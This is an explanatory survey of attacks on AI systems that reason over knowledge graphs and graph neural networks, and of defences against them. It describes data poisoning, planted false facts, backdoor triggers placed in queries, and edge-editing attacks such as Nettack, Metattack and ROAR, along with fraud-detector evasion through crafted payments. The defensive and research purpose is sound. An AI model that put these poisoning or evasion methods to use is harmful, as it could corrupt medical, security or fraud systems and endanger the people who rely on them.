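# Protecting Fielded AI Systems Against Data Poisoning and Adversarial Graphs That Corrupt Symbolic Reasoning

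## How AI systems reason over symbols and how an attacker can reach them

Symbolic reasoning draws conclusions from explicit facts and rules, such as the entries in a medical database or the clauses of a logic program. Many AI systems in use today combine it with neural networks, which are trained to find patterns in data. A bank's fraud model classifies accounts by the payments that link them, a security analyst's search tool chains together facts about malware, and a coding assistant looks up which function calls which. Outsiders can often influence the data these systems depend on. By changing a few entries, an attacker can lead a system to a false conclusion even though every step of its reasoning works as designed.

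### Facts, rules and graphs

*Neuro-Symbolic AI for Military Applications* (Hagos and Rawat, 2024) describes a classic symbolic system as a knowledge base of facts and rules, plus a reasoning engine that applies the rules to the facts. A fact is often written as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Santiago, capital of, Chile). A set of triples forms a graph, with the subjects and objects as nodes and the relations as labelled edges. In *RDF 1.2 Concepts and Abstract Data Model* (2026), a W3C web standard for such data, asserting a triple means claiming that the relation holds, and asserting a graph means asserting every triple in it. The standard does not require software to detect contradictions between triples.

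A knowledge graph is a store of such facts. *Knowledge Graphs* (Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a graph intended to gather and pass on knowledge of the world, though it acknowledges that other definitions exist. The modern use of the term dates from 2012, when Google announced its Knowledge Graph. Amazon, LinkedIn, Microsoft and others followed, and companies now use such graphs for search, recommendations, risk assessment and personal assistants. A simple statement like the one about Santiago fits in a single edge, but "all capitals are cities" needs a rule. From the statement and the rule, a system can infer that Santiago is a city, even though nobody entered that fact.

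A multi-hop query is a question whose answer requires chaining two or more facts together. *On the Security Risks of Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (Xi, Du and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an analyst who asks how to mitigate the malware that targets BusyBox (a software package) and launches denial-of-service attacks. The system starts from the two known items, finds the malware linked to each, keeps what appears in both sets, and then follows a "mitigated by" edge to the answer. Exact matching like this becomes very slow as queries grow, and it fails when a fact is missing, as often happens in real graphs. Many systems therefore use embeddings. Neural networks represent every entity and the query as points in a mathematical space, and the system returns the entities nearest to the query. This compensates for missing facts, but it also means that one new triple can shift the positions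 of everything near it.

A graph neural network (GNN) classifies the nodes or edges of a graph by combining information about each node with information from its neighbours. Fraud detection is a typical use, since a new account with an innocent profile may be linked to known fraudsters. Although a GNN applies no written rules, an attacker can tamper with the explicit links in its input in the same way as with triples. A neuro-symbolic system joins a neural network to a logical component. In a car, the network might turn a camera image into the symbol "stop sign", from which a rule derives "brake". Hagos and Rawat expect such systems to matter in civilian fields including healthcare, finance and transport.

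### A valid inference from a false fact

Take an invented hospital system with two facts and one rule. The facts are (drug A, blocks, enzyme E) and (enzyme E, breaks down, drug B). The rule is:

blocks(x, e) and breaks_down(e, y) → warn(x, y)

Under this rule, if one drug blocks an enzyme that the body needs to clear another, the system warns against giving them together, because the second drug will build up. A doctor who prescribes drugs A and B sees this warning.

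If an attacker deletes the first fact, the rule no longer applies and the doctor sees no warning. If the attacker instead adds a false third fact, (drug C, blocks, enzyme E), the system warns against giving C with B, and a patient may go without a safe treatment.

The reasoning engine has made no mistake in either case. Philosophers call an argument valid when its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false, and sound when it is valid and its premises are true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives this example: if all toasters are made of gold, and everything made of gold is a time-travel device, then all toasters are time-travel devices. The argument is valid but unsound because its premises are false, and checking the inference more carefully or proving the reasoning engine correct would not fix them. *Oracle Poisoning*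 (Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem, "incorrect conclusions through correct reasoning", in AI agents that query a database of software code.

The deletion works slightly differently from the addition. No warning follows from the facts that remain, and the harm comes when the doctor takes the lack of a warning to mean safety. That assumes the graph contains every interaction that matters. An attacker can easily exploit this assumption because, as Hogan and colleagues explain, knowledge graphs represent incomplete information by omitting the edge. A fact that an attacker removed therefore looks exactly like a fact that nobody had entered yet.

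With a rule this simple, adding facts can only add warnings, so an attacker who can add facts but not delete them cannot suppress the warning about A and B. The rule loses this protection if the hospital amends it to read "warn, unless the pair is on the list of cleared combinations", because the attacker can then suppress the warning by adding a single triple, (drug A, cleared with, drug B). Systems that rank answers by embeddings lack the protection altogether, since an added fact can push the right answer down the ranking.

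Logical rules can help detect planted facts. A rule that no drug can both block an enzyme and leave it unaffected would reveal a conflict if a planted fact contradicted a true one already in the graph. But someone must have written that rule, and it would not show which of the two facts was false.

### Points of entry

An attacker can reach such a system at several points, and defending one usually does little to protect the others.

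Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, reserve the term "data poisoning" for attacks at the training stage, in which the attacker inserts or modifies examples that a model learns from. Writers on knowledge graphs use the term more broadly, for planted or altered data that a system will learn from or look up later. The broader sense is more useful for symbolic systems because many of them look facts up without learning from them.

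An attacker can also corrupt a graph through its source documents, because few large graphs are entered by hand. Xi and colleagues note that security firms must absorb new threat reports from open sources quickly, so false reports can get in. They add that even biomedical graphs, which rely more on curated sources, increasingly draw on third parties. GraphRAG is the most exposed. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers from documents fetched for the question; in GraphRAG, a language model first turns the documents into a knowledge graph. *GraphRAG under Fire* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who can only add text to the collection and does not edit the graph directly. *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs* (2025) considers edits to existing text instead. Graph-building software uses referring expressions, such as "the company" or "it", to decide when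 two mentions concern the same thing, so a small change of wording can attach a fact to the wrong entity.

Some attackers can write to the stored graph directly. *Oracle Poisoning* defines an insider as any authenticated user with write access. This includes many people in common set-ups, because the agents' tools share one database login that does not distinguish between users. An outsider has to trick such a user into running a command, or compromise the software that supplies the graph's data.

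The attacker may also leave the stored data alone and alter the input. In a fraud system, the attacker can do this by making a few payments to respectable accounts, which changes the graph the GNN classifies. Xi and colleagues describe a subtler version, which they call query misguiding. A malware author adds behaviour that the program does not need, the analyst records it as evidence, and the resulting query leads to the wrong remedy even though every fact in the knowledge graph is still true.

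Finally, an attacker can target the neural component that produces the symbols. NIST's taxonomy includes the case of black and white stickers on a road sign that mislead an image classifier. In a neuro-symbolic car, the logical component would then receive "speed limit" instead of "stop sign" and correctly apply the rule for speed limits.

Prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the text that a language model reads, is a separate problem. It often reaches the system by the same routes, but the attacks above plant false facts rather than instructions, so a filter that looks for suspicious commands will not detect them.

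### The attacker's goal, knowledge, access and budget

A threat model describes what the attacker wants and can do. Without one, a claim that a system is secure has no definite meaning. For graphs, the most important parts of a threat model are the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and budget.

An attack is targeted when the attacker picks particular queries or items and tries to leave the rest unaffected, and untargeted when the attacker wants to cause general damage. According to *RAG Safety* (2025), most attacks on knowledge graphs are targeted and insert triples to corrupt predictions about chosen entities, while a more recent untargeted attack uses logic rules to find the triples whose alteration does the most harm to the graph as a whole. People tend to notice untargeted attacks because accuracy drops. Vassilev and colleagues call targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging to defend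 against". Liang and colleagues use the same terms differently, calling an attack targeted if the attacker needs one specific wrong answer and untargeted if any wrong answer will do.

A backdoor is a planted fault that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. In image recognition, the attacker usually has to act twice, first to poison the training data and then to add the trigger, such as a small patch, to the picture. With knowledge graphs, the attacker can skip the second step because analysts supply the trigger themselves by asking an ordinary question. In Xi and colleagues' example, the trigger is any query that fits a chosen pattern, such as a question about mitigating malware that targets BusyBox. The planted answer is "reset the credentials", which is useless against some of that malware.

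An attacker's knowledge of a system ranges from white-box, where they know everything about it, to black-box, where they know little or nothing about its internal workings and can at most send it queries. For graphs, it helps to consider separately what the attacker knows about the facts, the model and the questions users will ask. The attacker in Xi and colleagues' study knows part of the graph and the general type of model, while the one in *GraphRAG under Fire* knows only the questions and must guess the relations behind them. Researchers study white-box attackers to find the worst case, but real attackers may use cruder methods. Vassilev and colleagues cite an investigation of a commercial phishing detector, which found that attackers evaded it by cropping, masking or blurring images rather than using the optimisation methods common in the research literature.

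An attacker's access includes both where they can enter the system and whether they can add, edit, or delete records. Adding is usually easiest because open collections accept contributions, but it leaves a new record that a defender can inspect. Editing and deleting generally require more privileges but leave less evidence. An edited record keeps its legitimate origin, and a deleted one leaves no trace unless the system keeps a log.

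The budget is the amount of change the attacker can make. Xi and colleagues cap the number of planted facts at n, written |G⁺| ≤ n, where G⁺ is the set of planted facts. Studies of GNNs often count altered edges. These counts are convenient, but they treat all changes as equally difficult. A fraudster can easily open a fake account, but may have to break into a long-standing customer's account to forge a link from it. An attack that changes only a small percentage of the graph can still succeed. In the hospital example, one planted fact was enough, and it would still be enough if the graph held a hundred million others.

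### Measuring attacks and defences

The attack success rate is the share of targeted queries or inputs on which the attacker gets the intended error. If an attacker targets 200 queries and 150 return the planted answer, the rate is 75%. Where any wrong answer counts as a success, the rate must be compared with the system's ordinary performance. Liang and colleagues' formula for that case counts every target query whose response differs from the truth, so a system that normally gets a fifth of the target queries wrong would show a 20% attack success rate without an attack.

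Defences are also measured by their false positive rate, the share of clean items that a detector wrongly flags. Because poison is rare, even a low rate can produce far more false alarms than correct ones. If 100 triples in a graph of ten million are false, a detector that finds all 100 but also flags 1% of the true ones will raise about 100,000 alarms, of which roughly one in a thousand will be correct. Deleting everything it flags would also remove about 100,000 true facts, more than most attackers could delete.

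Both numbers depend on who is attacking. An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. For example, a filter that discards every fact found in only one document might work perfectly against older attacks that planted each lie once, but an attacker who learns of the filter can put each lie in two documents. In the wider field, Vassilev and colleagues report that one group of researchers bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial inputs and that another circumvented 13 published defences by tailoring an attack to each. They recommend that anyone who proposes a defence also try hard to break it. Testing a defence only against attacks that predate it gives little evidence of how it will perform against the next attacker, because its designers could prepare for those attacks.

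### What "protected" can mean

In its strongest everyday sense, protection means preventing the attacker from making the change, for example by giving AI agents read-only access to a database. The great advantage of prevention is that it does not depend on recognising false information, but it stops only attackers who would have used the blocked route. A read-only graph will still take in falsehoods if the documents it is built from contain them.

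Detection means noticing the change, ideally before anyone relies on it. There are theoretical reasons to expect limited success. Vassilev and colleagues cite a proof that detecting adversarial inputs is as hard as classifying them correctly. They also observe that methods for cleaning training data work better when the attacker controls a large fraction of it, which makes a careful attacker who inserts only three false facts difficult to detect.

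Recovery means returning the system to a correct state once the attack is known. This requires provenance, a record of where each piece of data came from and who changed it. The W3C standard now allows one triple to serve as the object of another, so a graph can record that Bob claims Alice's family name is Liddell without asserting the claim as fact. If Bob is found to have lied, an operator can find everything that came from him. The hospital can quickly restore its deleted fact, but it must also trace every patient who received A and B together while the fact was missing, and any neural model trained on the bad data may need retraining.

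The remaining sense is a proved bound, or certificate, which is a proof that no change within a stated budget can alter a given output. For rules without exceptions, the proof can consist of counting the separate chains of facts that support the output. The warning about A and B depends on a single chain, so one deletion removes it. If A affected B through three different enzymes, and the three chains shared no facts, the warning would remain after any two deletions.

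Neural components need other methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe one that splits the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each and takes a vote. If a fixed rule assigns each record to one part, each record that an attacker inserts or deletes can corrupt at most one model. If 50 models vote 35 to 15, nine such changes leave the vote at 26 to 24 at worst, so the answer stands, but a tenth could produce a tie. Each model trains on only a fiftieth of the data, however, which usually lowers accuracy. A certificate guarantees only that the output will not change, so an answer that was wrong before the attack stays wrong. The number of changes it covers also has to match what the attacker can do. A proof that covers ten altered edges gives no assurance against one forged document from which the software extracts fifty.

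## Graph neural networks under edited edges

Graph neural networks combine each node's data with its neighbours' through a process known as message passing. Each node starts with a list of numbers that describe it, called its features, such as the age and turnover of an account. In each layer of the network, every node collects its neighbours' lists, averages them with its own and multiplies the result by weights that the network learned in training. After two layers, a node's list depends on everything within two steps of it. The graph convolutional network (GCN), the standard model in this research, computes a layer as

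H′ = σ(Â H W)

Each row of H is one node's current list of numbers. Multiplying H by Â, a scaled table of the graph's edges, takes a weighted average of each node's list and its neighbours' lists. W holds the learned weights, and σ is a simple nonlinear function. An attacker who adds or deletes an edge changes Â.

Averaging over neighbours usually improves accuracy because linked nodes tend to be alike, a property called homophily. For example, scientific papers mostly cite papers on their own topic. Most attacks on these networks add links between dissimilar nodes.

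### Mean and median

Suppose a bank's model flags an account when the mean fraud score of its neighbours is 0.5 or more. One account has three neighbours, which score 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. The mean is 0.70, so the model flags it. The owner then sends small payments to two accounts that score 0.1 each, which makes them neighbours too. The mean falls to 2.3 / 5 = 0.46, and the model no longer flags the account, although its links to the three suspicious accounts remain.

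A model that took the median would still flag the account, because the median of 0.1, 0.1, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 is 0.6. But a third payment to an account scoring 0.1 would bring the number of neighbours to six, and the median would drop to 0.35, the average of the two middle scores, 0.1 and 0.6.

Switching from mean to median therefore forces this attacker to make one extra payment. The number of payments needed grows with the number of existing neighbours. Against an account with thirty neighbours that all score 0.7, the attacker would need sixteen payments to defeat the mean and thirty to defeat the median. A real network has learned weights and many features, so nobody can work out the effect of an edge by hand, but an attacker can use a computer to search for the best edges.

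### Nettack and Metattack

Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, carried out the first study of such a search against neural networks that classify nodes. Their algorithm, Nettack, attacks one target node at a time. It looks for the edited graph that maximises

max over c ≠ old of (ln Z_c − ln Z_old)

where Z_c is the probability that the model assigns to class c for the target, and Z_old is the probability of the target's original class. Once this quantity is positive, the model misclassifies the target. In the test-time version of the attack the model stays fixed. In the poisoning version, which is harder for the attacker, the model trains afresh on the edited graph.

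There are too many combinations of edits to try them all, so Nettack chooses edits one at a time. It trains a simplified stand-in for the real model, calculates how much each permitted edit would change the target's score, makes the best edit, and repeats the calculation until it has used up its budget of edits. The attacker hopes that edits that fool the stand-in will also fool the real model.

The budget counts changed edges and changed features together, and in the main experiments it was the target's number of neighbours plus two. For the account in the example, that would be five edits, more than its number of real neighbours. Zügner and colleagues also required the edits to be hard to notice. The distribution of links per node had to stay almost the same, according to a statistical test, and the attacker could add a word to a paper's features only if it often appeared alongside words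 already there. Without the second rule, Nettack added words like "chemical" to papers on probabilistic models. These rules are reasonable for a citation network, but a fraud team is more likely to examine individual accounts than whole-graph statistics, so passing such tests is weak evidence that an attack would go unnoticed at a bank.

On Cora-ML, a network of 2,810 papers and 7,981 citations, a GCN classified 90% of the target papers correctly when trained on the clean graph and 1% when trained on a graph poisoned by Nettack. Adding random links to papers of other classes left 61% correct, so most of the damage came from Nettack's choice of edits. The attacker can also leave the target alone and manipulate only nodes near it, as a fraudster might do with hijacked accounts. This indirect attack was much less effective, and the GCN still classified 67% of targets correctly when the attacker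 controlled five of the target's neighbours. The direct attack remained effective when the attacker saw only a tenth of the graph, while the indirect attack needed about three quarters.

*Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019) introduced an attack, usually called Metattack, on the whole classifier instead of single nodes. It looks for the edited graph G′ that maximizes the model's error after training on G′. Testing each candidate edit directly would require a new training run, so Metattack trains a stand-in model for 100 steps and works backwards through all of them to estimate how a slight change to each possible edge would have altered the final error. It adds or deletes the edge with the largest estimated effect, then repeats the process. The attacker does not know the true classes of the unlabelled nodes, so the algorithm uses its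 own predictions instead. The edits must stay within a budget, follow the same rule on links per node, and leave every node with at least one link.

Changing 5% of the edges raised the GCN's error from 16.6% to 24.5% on Cora-ML and from 6.4% to 22.5% on a network of political blogs. On Citeseer, another citation network, the GCN did worse after the attack than a simple classifier that ignored the links.

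Zügner and Günnemann also tested whether the damage comes from the trained weights or from the graph the model is given, using a version of Cora-ML with a quarter of its edges modified. A GCN with weights trained on the clean graph scored 85% on the clean graph and 83% on the corrupted one. With weights trained on the corrupted graph, it scored only 52% even on the clean one. An operator who removes every false edge after training therefore repairs very little until the model is retrained.

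Nettack is a greater concern than Metattack for a fraud team. A fraudster wants one account to pass and doesn't need a classifier that is wrong everywhere, which the bank would notice. Metattack is also hard to scale up, because changing 5% of the edges means about 400 changes in Cora-ML but five million in a network of a hundred million payments. A saboteur with access to the training data is more likely to use Metattack. The 2025 paper *Exploiting Meta-Learning-based Poisoning Attacks for Graph Link Prediction* applies Metattack's approach to models that predict missing links, a task behind many recommendation systems.

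### The main families of defence

About 80% of Metattack's edits on Cora-ML were insertions, and most of those joined nodes of different classes. Many defences try to exploit patterns like these.

The most direct defence is to drop unlikely edges. Before training, Jaccard-GCN compares the features of each pair of connected nodes and removes the edge if they share too small a fraction of their combined features. GNNGuard makes a similar comparison in every layer of the network.

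Low-rank cleaning uses the large-scale structure of the graph. A few dominant patterns, such as big clusters of related papers, account for much of a real graph's table of links. SVD-GCN keeps those patterns and discards the rest, because Nettack's scattered edits tend to fall in the part it discards. ProGNN learns a cleaned graph together with the classifier, favouring graphs that have few edges, have a simple structure and link similar nodes.

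Robust aggregation changes how a node combines its neighbours' data, as the median did in the example. Soft-Median-GDC uses a smoothed version of the median because an ordinary median makes the network hard to train. RGCN represents each node by a probability distribution and gives less weight to features with high variance.

The last family of defenses changes how the model is trained. In adversarial training, the developer attacks the graph or the model's internal values during training so that the model learns to classify correctly anyway. GRAND, a milder method, hides features at random and trains the model to give consistent answers. *Unifying Adversarial Perturbation for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) found that perturbing a model during training helped it cope with random extra edges, up to 30% of the graph. But the gap between 61% and 1% in the Nettack experiment suggests that random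 edges are a weak test.

### Attacks designed for each defence

Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, surveyed 49 published defences and found that almost none of their designers had tested them against adaptive attacks. The designers had usually attacked an ordinary GCN and then given the resulting graph to the defended model. Mujkanovic and colleagues chose seven defences to test with adaptive attacks: Jaccard-GCN, SVD-GCN, ProGNN, GNNGuard, RGCN, GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC. They fixed the selection before running any experiments, and tuned each defence to be more robust than it was with its published settings. They did not test adversarial training.

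Mujkanovic and colleagues assume an attacker who knows everything, including the defence. Against a filter like Jaccard-GCN, the attacker only needs to search the edges that the filter would keep. In the bank example, the fraudster would pay respectable accounts whose profiles resemble their own. Mujkanovic and colleagues had a first working attack on Jaccard-GCN in about half an hour.

The researchers took three days to develop an attack on SVD-GCN. Its cleaning step makes the usual search for harmful edges unstable, because a tiny change to the graph can alter the cleaned version unpredictably. During the search only, they replaced that step with a simple formula that estimates how much of each new edge would remain after cleaning. The search then found edges that did remain, often links to nodes with many neighbours. ProGNN needed more adjustments. The first attacks worked only if the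 model trained from the same random starting point, so the researchers searched against several copies with different starting points and dropped a term from the training that was slow to compute. They always ran the final test against the complete defence.

Across a range of attack budgets, robustness was on average 40% lower under these adaptive attacks than under the non-adaptive ones. SVD-GCN's accuracy on Cora-ML fell below 24% after the attack changed 2% of the edges. Almost half of the defences did worse than an undefended GCN, and most of the others made little difference. GRAND and the median-based defence kept some advantage in some settings, but less than their designers had reported.

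These results are an upper limit on the defences' robustness, since a better attack might do more damage. They also assume an attacker with perfect knowledge, which Mujkanovic and colleagues acknowledge is unlikely in practice. But a fraudster could exploit a filter with less knowledge, for example by guessing that the bank distrusts links between dissimilar accounts and choosing similar ones instead.

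### Recent benchmarks and defences

*Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent comparison, reports more favourable results for GNNGuard. It covers more than 453,000 experiments with seven attacks on six graphs. When the attacker could change one edge per target at test time, Nettack flipped an average of about 28% of initially correct classifications by undefended models on the three homophilous graphs. With GNNGuard, the average across all seven attacks was about 5%. However, the benchmark deliberately left out attacks tailored to defeat each defence, so it mainly shows how GNNGuard performs against an attacker who does not know it is in use. GNNGuard also failed on Chameleon, a graph where linked nodes tend to differ, because it deleted every edge. This reduced the attacks' success rate to zero, but a fraud model that ignored false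 links by deleting every edge would be useless for finding fraud rings.

Ngo and colleagues found that earlier studies had overstated the attacks' success by testing too few targets with many neighbours. Attacks flipped only 5% to 28% of such targets, even without a defence. This agrees with the averaging example and with Mujkanovic and colleagues' finding that the number of edits needed usually grows in proportion to the target's number of neighbours. The difficulty of flipping well-connected targets helps protect long-established accounts from being framed, but it is less help against a fraudster, who can open a new account and keep its number of links low.

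They also tested a crude attack that chooses edges by simple rules about features and numbers of neighbours, without any model of the victim. It was the most successful attack in 19 of 45 test-time settings against defended models on the homophilous graphs. A defence that has withstood sophisticated attacks may therefore have done so partly because those attacks were poorly suited to it.

A graph's large size gives only limited protection. On a graph of 169,343 papers, only three of the seven attacks finished within the 120-hour limit. One of these was SGA, which searches only the part of the graph around the target. It changed a GCN's predictions for 37% of targets with one edit per target, and for 59% with five.

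*GJDNet* (2026) reports the best accuracy on several graphs under an attack that changes up to a quarter of the edges. It also reports stable results under Nettack, where the accuracy of GCN-Jaccard and RGCN drops sharply after two edits. Resistance to Nettack is a minimum requirement, though, because the attack is eight years older than this defence.

### Certificates for edges, features and labels

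A certificate avoids this contest because its proof also covers edits that nobody has thought of. The usual method for test-time edits is randomised smoothing. The operator makes many copies of the graph, randomly edits each one, classifies the target in all of them and takes the majority answer.

A simplified version shows why this gives a guarantee. Suppose the random edits only delete edges, each with probability 0.8, and 95% of the copies give the answer "fraud". If the attacker adds one edge, the deletion step removes it from 80% of the copies, and those copies have the same distribution as before the attack. At least 0.8 × 95% = 76% of copies therefore still answer "fraud". With two added edges the figure is 0.64 × 95% ≈ 61%, which is still a majority. With three it is about 49%, so a majority is no longer guaranteed. The drawback is that the model must classify accounts with four fifths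 of their links missing. The operator also has to estimate the 95% from a sample, so the guarantee holds only with high probability.

Random additions need special care because a typical graph has very few of its possible edges. Cora-ML has nearly four million possible edges and about 8,000 real ones, so randomly adding 1% of the missing edges would create almost 40,000 false ones. *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (2020) adapted smoothing to such sparse data, using an amount of computation that does not depend on the size of the graph.

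Poisoning is harder to certify, since the proof must cover every model that could result from training on altered data. *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first such certificates for altered node features, with a method called QPCert. The method uses the fact that training an extremely wide neural network is equivalent to fitting a support vector machine, an older and much simpler kind of classifier. The best fit obeys known equations, so checking whether any permitted poisoning could flip a prediction becomes an optimisation problem that standard software can solve. If none could, the prediction is certified. To cover backdoors, QPCert also lets the attacker alter the features of the node under test.

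QPCert can certify some predictions even when the attacker alters every labelled node, provided each alteration is small, but it does not cover changed edges. The guarantee is exact only for infinitely wide networks, though it holds with high probability for wide enough finite ones. The optimisation problem grows quickly with the number of labelled nodes, so the experiments on real graphs used only 10 or 20 per class.

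Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024) applied the same equivalence to flipped training labels in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*. Their method, LabelCert, involves no approximation, so within its assumptions, some set of flips would change any prediction that fails the test. On a well-known small social network of karate club members, they found that a single wrong label can cut a GCN's accuracy by 50%. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) extends this line of work to larger image datasets, but not to graphs.

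The most practical of the poisoning certificates uses the voting scheme from the previous section, in which many models each train on a separate part of the data. Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, showed why this scheme fails on graphs. Dividing Cora-ML's labels among 80 models leaves each with about ten, and the vote is then about 40% accurate, compared with 79% for a single GCN trained on all the labels. Dividing the edges more than about 50 ways leaves almost no connected nodes. In their solution, ST-GPA, each model enlarges its own part of the data, either by predicting labels for more nodes or by adding links between nodes it predicts are in the same class, and then trains on the result. An altered edge or label still affects only one model's vote, and accuracy returned to 70–80% in most cases.

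| Certificate | What the attacker may change | Budget | Size reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| QPCert | Node features | Small changes, even to all labelled nodes | 4,660 nodes, 20 of them labelled |
| LabelCert | Training labels | 10% of labels, with about 33% of test nodes certified | At most 100 to 200 labels |
| ST-GPA for labels | Training labels | At most 40 labels with 80 models | 169,343 nodes |
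| ST-GPA for edges | Edges, before training | At most 400 edges with 800 models | 19,717 nodes |

The budgets for ST-GPA are maximums that apply only when all the models agree, and most predictions have a smaller margin. If an attacker may change both labels and edges on a small graph, there is only enough data for about ten models, and almost no prediction is guaranteed to withstand even one change.

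False edges cannot affect a classifier that ignores edges, so a certified model is useful only if its guaranteed accuracy exceeds that classifier's accuracy. On Cora-ML, such a classifier scores 74%, against 79% for the GCN. Gosch and colleagues report that PGNNCert, a voting method from 2025, falls below this baseline, while ST-GPA beats it over a range of budgets. The added links help only where nodes tend to connect to others of the same class. In experiments on artificial graphs, the method began to help when 60% of edges joined nodes of the same class and worked well when more than 70% did. Fraudsters who trade mainly with honest customers could push a payment network below that level.

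### Edits a real attacker can make

*Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026), a survey, cautions that real adversaries may not be able to rewrite arbitrary edges. In a payment network, a customer can open accounts, fill in their profiles and choose whom to pay. The customer cannot normally erase a past payment or create one between two strangers without breaking into the strangers' accounts or the bank's systems. On a review site, a spammer can post reviews but not remove other people's.

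An ordinary customer cannot delete edges, which helps some defences more than others. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that deleting edges was disproportionately effective against GNNGuard, GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC. A bank could also take account of who created each edge. The benchmark graphs treat edges as having no direction, so a payment to a respectable shop counts as much as a payment from one. If the model gave more weight to incoming payments, the fraudster in the example would have to persuade the holders of two respectable accounts to send money, or hijack those accounts.

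The certificates fit these powers less well. ST-GPA allows the attacker to change edges and labels, but it assumes that the nodes and their features are clean. Because it uses the features to decide which model receives each edge, a fraudster who edits an account's profile could move all of that account's edges to different models. The proof does not cover this or newly opened accounts. Gosch and colleagues cite a separate certificate against injected nodes, which uses randomised smoothing, but it does not apply to the edits that ST-GPA covers.

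Choi, Kim and Whang (2024), in *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks*, come closest to modeling realistic fraud. They simulated gangs that add new nodes to a graph so that a fraud detector classifies the gang's existing members as honest. Their method, MonTi, generates all the new nodes and links at once for a whole group of targets, and can give some new nodes more links than others. It outperformed earlier node-adding attacks on five graphs from real cases of spam reviews, fake news and medical insurance fraud.

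In *Budgeted Indirect Adversarial Attack on Graph-Based Anomaly Detection in Sensor Networks* (2025), an attacker alters the readings of a few sensors in an industrial system to make the detector misjudge another sensor that the attacker cannot tamper with. The detector's F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of anomalies found, fell by 36% to 50% on average. Indirect attacks were weaker than direct ones in the Nettack experiments, but the attacker there used random neighbours, while this attacker chose the sensors carefully.

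None of these studies attacked a fraud detector or recommendation system in live use. A live system has defences that the benchmarks leave out, such as identity checks on new accounts, payment limits and staff who investigate alerts, but its attackers can also try repeatedly, using different accounts.

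## Question answering over cyber-threat and medical knowledge graphs

The graphs in the previous section had a single kind of link, and the networks only had to classify nodes. A knowledge graph has many kinds of link, and its users ask questions that require combining several facts. An attacker can corrupt the answers by planting false facts in the graph or by influencing the question.

### How embeddings answer a query

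In an embedding-based system, each relation is a move from one entity's position to another's. The analyst in the first section asked how to mitigate the malware that targets BusyBox and launches denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks. Using invented coordinates in only two dimensions, suppose BusyBox lies at (1, 2) and DDoS attacks at (6, 4).

The system first projects from each known item. The relation "targeted by" adds (2, 1), moving from BusyBox to (3, 3), roughly where the malware that targets it should lie. "Launched by" adds (−3, −2), moving from DDoS attacks to (3, 2). An intersection step combines the two points, here by averaging them, into (3, 2.5). A final projection, "mitigated by", adds (1, 3) and arrives at (4, 5.5). The system then returns the nearest remedy, "credential reset" at (4, 5.4). The next nearest, "firmware update", lies at (6, 5.5).

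Real systems use hundreds of dimensions, and they train neural networks on sample questions with known answers to carry out the projections and intersections. Some systems use boxes instead of points. A box can cover several entities at once, which suits an intermediate result like "all malware that targets BusyBox". The intersection is then roughly the region where two boxes overlap.

According to *Prompt-fused framework for Inductive Logical Query Answering* (2024), embeddings can compensate for missing facts and cope with erroneous ones. That holds for random errors, but an attacker can choose errors that all shift an entity in the same direction. Training places each entity where it best fits its facts. If training minimises squared distances and everything else stays fixed, BusyBox ends up at the average of the positions its facts imply. Suppose three true facts imply (1, 2) and the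 attacker adds one false fact that implies (11, 2). BusyBox moves to (3.5, 2), the query ends at (5.25, 5.5), and the system recommends a firmware update. With thirty true facts, the attacker would need eight false ones.

### Attacks on link prediction

The first attacks of this kind targeted link prediction, in which a system uses embeddings to guess whether a missing fact is true. In *Data Poisoning Attack against Knowledge Graph Embedding*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2019) calculated which way an entity's embedding would have to move to make a chosen fact look implausible. They scored every fact the attacker could add or delete by how far it would push the embedding in that direction, and made the few changes with the highest scores. They targeted entities rather than relations because each relation appears in far more facts. Freebase, a large public knowledge graph, had over 30 million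 entities but only 1,345 types of relation.

Zhang and colleagues also designed an indirect version that changes facts about entities several steps away from the target and relies on training to spread the effect. An operator who checks only the facts about the target will miss it, and the number of facts to check grows exponentially with the number of steps.

*Poisoning Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Relation Inference Patterns* (Bhardwaj, Kelleher and colleagues, 2021) exploited the logical patterns that embeddings learn. In its example, a bank's system correctly predicts that Karl is affiliated with a mobster. The attacker adds facts that connect Karl to Bob, who is above suspicion, through a chain of relations that usually implies affiliation. Karl's predicted link to Bob rises in the ranking and his link to the mobster falls, although the attacker never stated that Karl and Bob were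 affiliated. The attacker had full knowledge of the model. The same group's *Adversarial Attacks on Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Instance Attribution Methods* (2021) found the existing facts that most influenced a prediction and deleted or altered them, which did up to 62% more damage than earlier attacks.

### ROAR

Xi and colleagues' founding study of attacks on knowledge-graph question answering moved from single missing facts to complete queries, and from an attacker with full knowledge to one with partial knowledge. The first version of their attack, ROAR, plants false facts in the graph, the second adds misleading evidence to the analyst's query, and the third does both.

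The attacker starts by building a surrogate, a smaller copy of the graph assembled from public sources, and trains a question-answering system on it. The next step is to work out where the entities near the trigger, such as BusyBox, would have to lie for the attack to succeed. ROAR searches for the positions that minimise

(average distance from target queries to the attacker's answer) + λ × (average distance from other queries to their correct answers)

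The first term makes the attack work, the second keeps it hidden by limiting its effect on other queries, and λ sets the balance between them.

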